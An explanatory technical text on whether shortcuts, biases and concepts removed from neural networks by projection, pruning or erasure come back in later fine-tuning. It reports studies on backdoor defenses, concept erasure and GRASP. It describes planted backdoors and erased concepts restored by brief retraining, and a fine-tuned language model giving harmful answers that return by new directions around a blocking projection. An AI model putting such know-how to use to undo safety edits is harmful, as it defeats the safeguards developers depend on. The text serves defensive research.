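### The gradient on a weight of zero

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cartons (y = 1) from other objects (y = −1) and ends in a logistic output layer with the score

s = r + w·a

Here a is 1 for a watermarked picture and −1 for a clean one, and r collects all the other evidence. A repair has set w to zero, but a is still in the activations. The classifier gives the true class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−ys)), and the loss on a picture is −ln p. The derivative of this loss with respect to w is

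−(1 − p)·y·a

Suppose p is 80% for every new picture, and the watermark agrees with the label on 95% of them. The product y·a is 1 for 95% of the pictures and −1 for the other 5%, so it averages 0.9, and the average derivative is −0.2 × 0.9 = −0.18. Training moves a weight against its derivative, so the first step makes w positive, and the watermark starts to count as evidence for "carton". If the classes are equally large and the watermark is equally common in both, y·a averages zero and so does the derivative. The shortcut therefore returns only if the activations still contain the artifact and using it lowers the loss on the new data.

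Reliance on the watermark can return strongly enough to cause errors. If r stays fixed, the loss is lowest at w ≈ 1.97, where the true class gets a probability of 97% when the watermark agrees with the label but only 36% when it doesn't. The average loss has fallen from 0.22 to 0.08, but the classifier, which was right about every picture before fine-tuning, is now wrong about every picture in the two small groups. In real training r would change too, and better use of the valid evidence would reduce the benefit of using the watermark.

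The size of the derivative also depends on how well the classifier already fits the new pictures. The derivative is −0.009 when p is 99% and −0.36 when p is 60%. A repair that damages class features, as P-ClArC did in several networks, therefore makes the artifact more useful in later training.

### Ways around a projection or a mask

Delzer and Bender warn that the layers below a fixed projection can move the artifact away from the concept direction v during fine-tuning. In the two-unit layer from the beginning, the watermark shifted the activation by (3, 4), which is five times v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the head's carton score is the component along c = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. If the watermark agrees with the label on most of the new pictures, the gradient changes the lower layers so that the watermark also shifts the activation along c. Once this extra shift has length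 1, the total shift is (3.8, 3.4). The projection removes the part along v and leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the watermark raises the carton score by 1 even though the head has not changed.

Freezing the layers below the projection prevents this, but the layers above can still learn to use information that the projection missed.

With unit pruning, the mask has to stay on during fine-tuning. If a developer only sets a unit's outgoing weights to zero once and then trains as usual, those weights can grow back, like w in the logistic example. Even if the mask stays on, other units can take over. One training step on the head changes each unit's weight in proportion to the watermark's shift in that unit. The watermark then changes the score by weight times shift, so each unit contributes in proportion to its squared shift. In the layer discussed earlier, where ten of 512 units accounted for 90% of the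 squared distance between the means, the shortcut still returns after those ten are pruned, but ten times more slowly at first. If the lower layers are also training, the remaining units can become better at detecting the watermark.

### Pruned concepts in language models

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested how quickly other neurons take over from pruned ones. They fine-tuned three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text. They ranked all neurons in each model by how differently they respond to place names and other words, pruned the top half, and retrained the model on the same task. The table gives F1 scores for names of all kinds, averaged over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

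| Stage | DistilBERT, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained nearly all of its performance after two epochs of retraining. This is weak evidence that pruning had left some information about the concept intact, because the original fine-tuning had needed only three epochs to teach the task. The retraining data also labeled place names directly, so retraining rewarded the pruned concept as strongly as possible. Fine-tuning rewards an artifact less strongly, because the artifact only helps to predict some other label.

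In DistilGPT2, pruning the place neurons did less damage than pruning the same number of neurons at random, so they can't have been especially important for the task. The model also ended up scoring well above its original level, which suggests that it learned more about the task in general during the extra epochs.

In DistilBERT, which has six layers, the concept moved to earlier layers. The last layer's share of the neurons that respond most to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while the fourth layer's share rose from 14% to 20%. Lo and colleagues report a similar move in DistilGPT2, where the last layer's share fell from 26% to 8%. However, in their random-pruning experiment, the last layer of DistilGPT2 had a share of only 7% before any pruning. Because these starting shares differ so much, the direction of the move in DistilGPT2 is uncertain. In GPT-2, the responsive neurons ended up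 spread fairly evenly across layers.

The neurons that came to represent the concept had often responded to something related before. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded most to words such as "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "1970". After two epochs, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian" along with "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Lo and colleagues call such neurons primed for relearning, but warn that the relationship is not clear. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept responding to words similar to their old ones, whether or not they had come to represent place names.

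If image classifiers behave the same way, units that detect thin strokes or gray overlays would be the most likely to replace a pruned watermark unit. A developer who checks only the pruned layer could miss the replacement, because it may form in an earlier layer.

### Bias scores that rise during fine-tuning

In Lo's experiment, the training data taught the pruned concept directly. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) studied a case closer to an artifact, in which gender merely correlates with what the model has to learn. They applied three methods for reducing gender bias to each of seven BERT-type language models. One fine-tunes the model to remove gender information through an orthogonal projection in its hidden layers. Another trains it on text with swapped gendered words, and the third trains it with stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of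 the network.

They then fine-tuned the models on three tasks: predicting a person's occupation from a biography, rating how similar two sentences are, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They measured bias every 500 training steps, up to 5,500, for two of the models and their debiased versions. In the occupation task, for example, bias was the difference between women and men in how often the model recognized the correct occupation. Bias scores rose on all three tasks for both debiased and ordinary models.

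Kaneko and colleagues attribute the rise in bias to the new data. Masculine words outnumbered feminine ones in all three datasets, by 139,575 to 55,588 in the sentence-inference data. The labels can also be biased, for instance if "A woman is walking" is labeled as following from "A nurse is walking". Debiasing failed to reduce bias in more models when the dataset was more imbalanced. With only three datasets, this could be a coincidence. The datasets also differed in size, and the sentence-similarity data had by far the fewest examples and therefore needed the fewest training steps.

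The rising scores alone don't show that an old bias came back. A model that has barely started to learn occupations makes similar mistakes for women and men, so its bias score can rise because it gets better at the task. The scores of ordinary models, which had never been debiased, rose as well. A 2021 study by Jin and colleagues had concluded that fine-tuning leaves debiased models unaffected, although it covered only one model and two datasets.

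### Return or new learning

Any network can learn a shortcut if it trains for long enough on data where the shortcut works. To find out whether a repair left part of the shortcut in place, a developer again needs a comparison network that was never trained on data in which the artifact correlates with the class. The developer gives both networks the same fine-tuning and measures the artifact's effect on pairs of pictures every few steps. If the effect grows much faster in the repaired network, some of the old shortcut probably survived. If it grows at the same rate in both, the repaired network is learning the shortcut from scratch.

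The gradient example shows why the speeds can differ. Suppose the watermark separates the activations by three standard deviations in the repaired network and by one in the comparison network, which encodes watermarks only incidentally. A new head then at first learns the watermark nine times as fast in the repaired network. The two networks should also fit the new pictures about equally well before fine-tuning, because a repaired network that gives the true class a probability of 60% instead of 80% would relearn the watermark twice as fast for that reason alone.

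*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) illustrates what can go wrong without such a comparison. Liu and Zhang tried to bring back objects and art styles that UCE and ESD had erased from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE works by a linear projection and ESD by fine-tuning. They briefly trained the edited models in two ways. Reverse guidance, which runs ESD's training objective backwards, was used for about 200 steps. DreamBooth, which teaches a generator a new subject from example pictures, was used for 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the requested object, averaged over ten kinds of object.

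| Erasure method | Before erasure | After erasure | After reverse guidance | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

In a timed test on one object, each recovery took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that the erasure methods only suppress concepts. But DreamBooth can teach a generator to draw things it has never drawn, so recovering an object this way doesn't show that the edited model still contained it. After DreamBooth, ESD models also matched the erased art styles about three times as strongly as the original model had, on a score that compares pictures with descriptions, which looks more like new training on the style than recovery of an old ability. Reverse guidance may also copy the concept back in if its training targets come from the unedited model, as the paper's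 notation suggests.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They studied backdoors, which are shortcuts an attacker plants by adding a pattern to some training pictures. They repaired the classifiers by pruning or several kinds of fine-tuning, after which the pattern hardly affected the output. Then they trained each network for five more epochs on a small set that again contained some pictures with the pattern. In pruned networks, the planted response returned to about 82% on average. It stayed low after the same training in control networks that had never had the backdoor.

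This is good evidence that pruning left part of the shortcut in place. The problem may be less severe for natural artifacts, because a pattern planted by an attacker usually predicts its class more reliably than a stain color does and is meant to override everything else in the picture.

The response stayed low even after the five extra epochs for one repair, in which Min and colleagues trained the network on pictures that had the pattern but kept their correct labels. They found that this repair had moved the network's weights further from the original ones than the other repairs had. They consider it impractical against attackers, since a defender doesn't normally know the pattern. But a developer who wants to remove a known watermark can use this repair by pasting the watermark onto pictures of every class.

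There seems to be no comparable test for projection. In such a test, researchers would project a natural artifact out of an image classifier, fine-tune the whole network on skewed pictures, and compare its relearning speed with the learning speed of a never-exposed network. Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the layers above the projection, but they chose the number of epochs by average-group accuracy on validation pictures. That rule favors stopping before a shortcut returns, so their results can't show how quickly the shortcut would have returned.

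Research on unlearning in language models uses a similar standard. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies models that recover forgotten text after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't include it. Its ideal is a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten text, which should not produce that text after the same fine-tuning. The corresponding test for a watermark would be to fine-tune on clean pictures only. If the watermark regained its influence, the model could not have learned to rely on it from the new data.

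### New data that correct an inherited bias

Skewed data can bring a shortcut back, but training on less skewed data can weaken it. In the logistic example, suppose w has grown to 1.97 and the developer then trains on balanced pictures. The network is confident when the watermark agrees with the label and mostly wrong when it doesn't. The average derivative is therefore about +0.30, and training pushes w back down.

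Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested how much fine-tuning data can change the bias of pretrained image classifiers. They trained a ResNet50 to recognize gender in CelebA photographs, and trained three comparison networks on other attributes, such as wearing a hat. Then they fine-tuned each network on 1,024 pictures to recognize one of eleven new attributes. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rate between women and men.

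For seven of the eleven attributes, the network trained on gender ended up no more biased than the comparison networks. The comparison networks had not trained on gender labels, so they serve much the same purpose as a never-exposed network. For the other four attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes, the gender-trained network was more biased. This extra bias disappeared with enough new pictures, about 512 for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Inherited bias was more likely to persist when the new attribute correlated strongly with gender or was harder to see than gender. Once the networks converged, any remaining bias came from the new data.

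Wang and Russakovsky then changed the new data. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and they fine-tuned a network that had learned its features from unlabeled pictures. They raised the share of women in the fine-tuning data but left the test data unchanged.

| Women among people with bags under their eyes, in the fine-tuning data | AUROC | Difference in false-alarm rates |
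|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The negative sign means the network raised more false alarms for men. Moving the share from 20% to 30% removed about two fifths of the bias without measurably reducing performance. When the researchers reweighted existing pictures instead of collecting new ones, the difference shrank less, from −0.45 to −0.34 at 30% and −0.17 at 40%. With only 128 pictures for fine-tuning, they needed larger changes to the data.

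All layers were free to change in these experiments. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that an earlier study found biases that persisted even after fine-tuning on unbiased data because that study had frozen some layers. Freezing the lower layers keeps them from moving an artifact around a projection when the data is skewed, but it can also keep them from unlearning the artifact when the data is balanced.

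### Blocking new reliance during fine-tuning

A developer can't always rebalance the data, for instance when no one knows which feature is the artifact. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRASP, a method that restricts the training steps instead. GRASP only prevents fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on a feature, and doesn't remove the feature from the activations.

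GRASP builds on LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and trains a small correction ΔW to add to it. The method has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, shortcut included.
2. For each ΔW, find the input direction v to which it responds most strongly, and the output direction u in which it responds. These are the top singular vectors of ΔW.
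3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the start. At every step, replace the gradient g of each matrix with

g' = g − (uᵀgv)·uvᵀ

This removes the part of the gradient that would strengthen the link from v to u. For example, if v is the second input and u is the first output, g' equals g except that the entry linking them is zero. Any link the original model already had stays unchanged. In the logistic example, the same step would remove the −0.18 and keep w at zero.

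The method assumes that the strongest change in ordinary fine-tuning comes from the shortcut. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this holds approximately if the shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, the real task spreads its effect over many directions, and the shortcut is so unexpected for the original model that it produces larger gradients than the task. If the task's average gradient is a fifth as strong as the shortcut's and spreads evenly over 25 directions, the product of the two cosines between the estimated and true directions is at least 1 − 2 × 0.2/√25 = 0.92, apart from sampling error.

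The GRASP paper tested the method only on language models. In the main experiment, a model with 32 billion weights was trained to write insecure code, a task that has the unwanted side effect of making such models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper compared GRASP with a variant that blocks a direction computed from labeled examples of harmful and harmless answers.

| Fine-tuning | Harmful answers, all | Harmful answers, coherent only | Task performance |
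|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Labeled direction, 1 epoch | 1.0% | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labeled direction, 2 epochs | 9.8% | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With the labeled direction, most of the effect on coherent answers had returned after the second epoch. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain that the model found new directions for the same trait. A fixed projection can fail in the same way when earlier layers can change. With GRASP, the effect did not return within three epochs.

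The other two experiments were less clear-cut. After training on bad medical advice, a smaller model gave harmful answers to general questions 2.7% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5% with GRASP, counting only coherent answers. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on financial advice from mostly right-leaning authors, the probability of a right-leaning answer to political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP, so GRASP left more than two fifths of the shift. The quality of the financial advice was 0.99 on a five-point scale with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning, both below the original model's 1.69.

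The assumption about the task is doubtful for a classifier that only separates cartons from other objects. The head has a single score, so the valid evidence for "carton" may also push the weights mainly in one direction. If that push is stronger than the watermark's, GRASP would block the class feature and let reliance on the watermark grow. Before using the direction GRASP found, a developer should test it on pairs of pictures with and without the watermark to check that it responds to the watermark and not to the carton.
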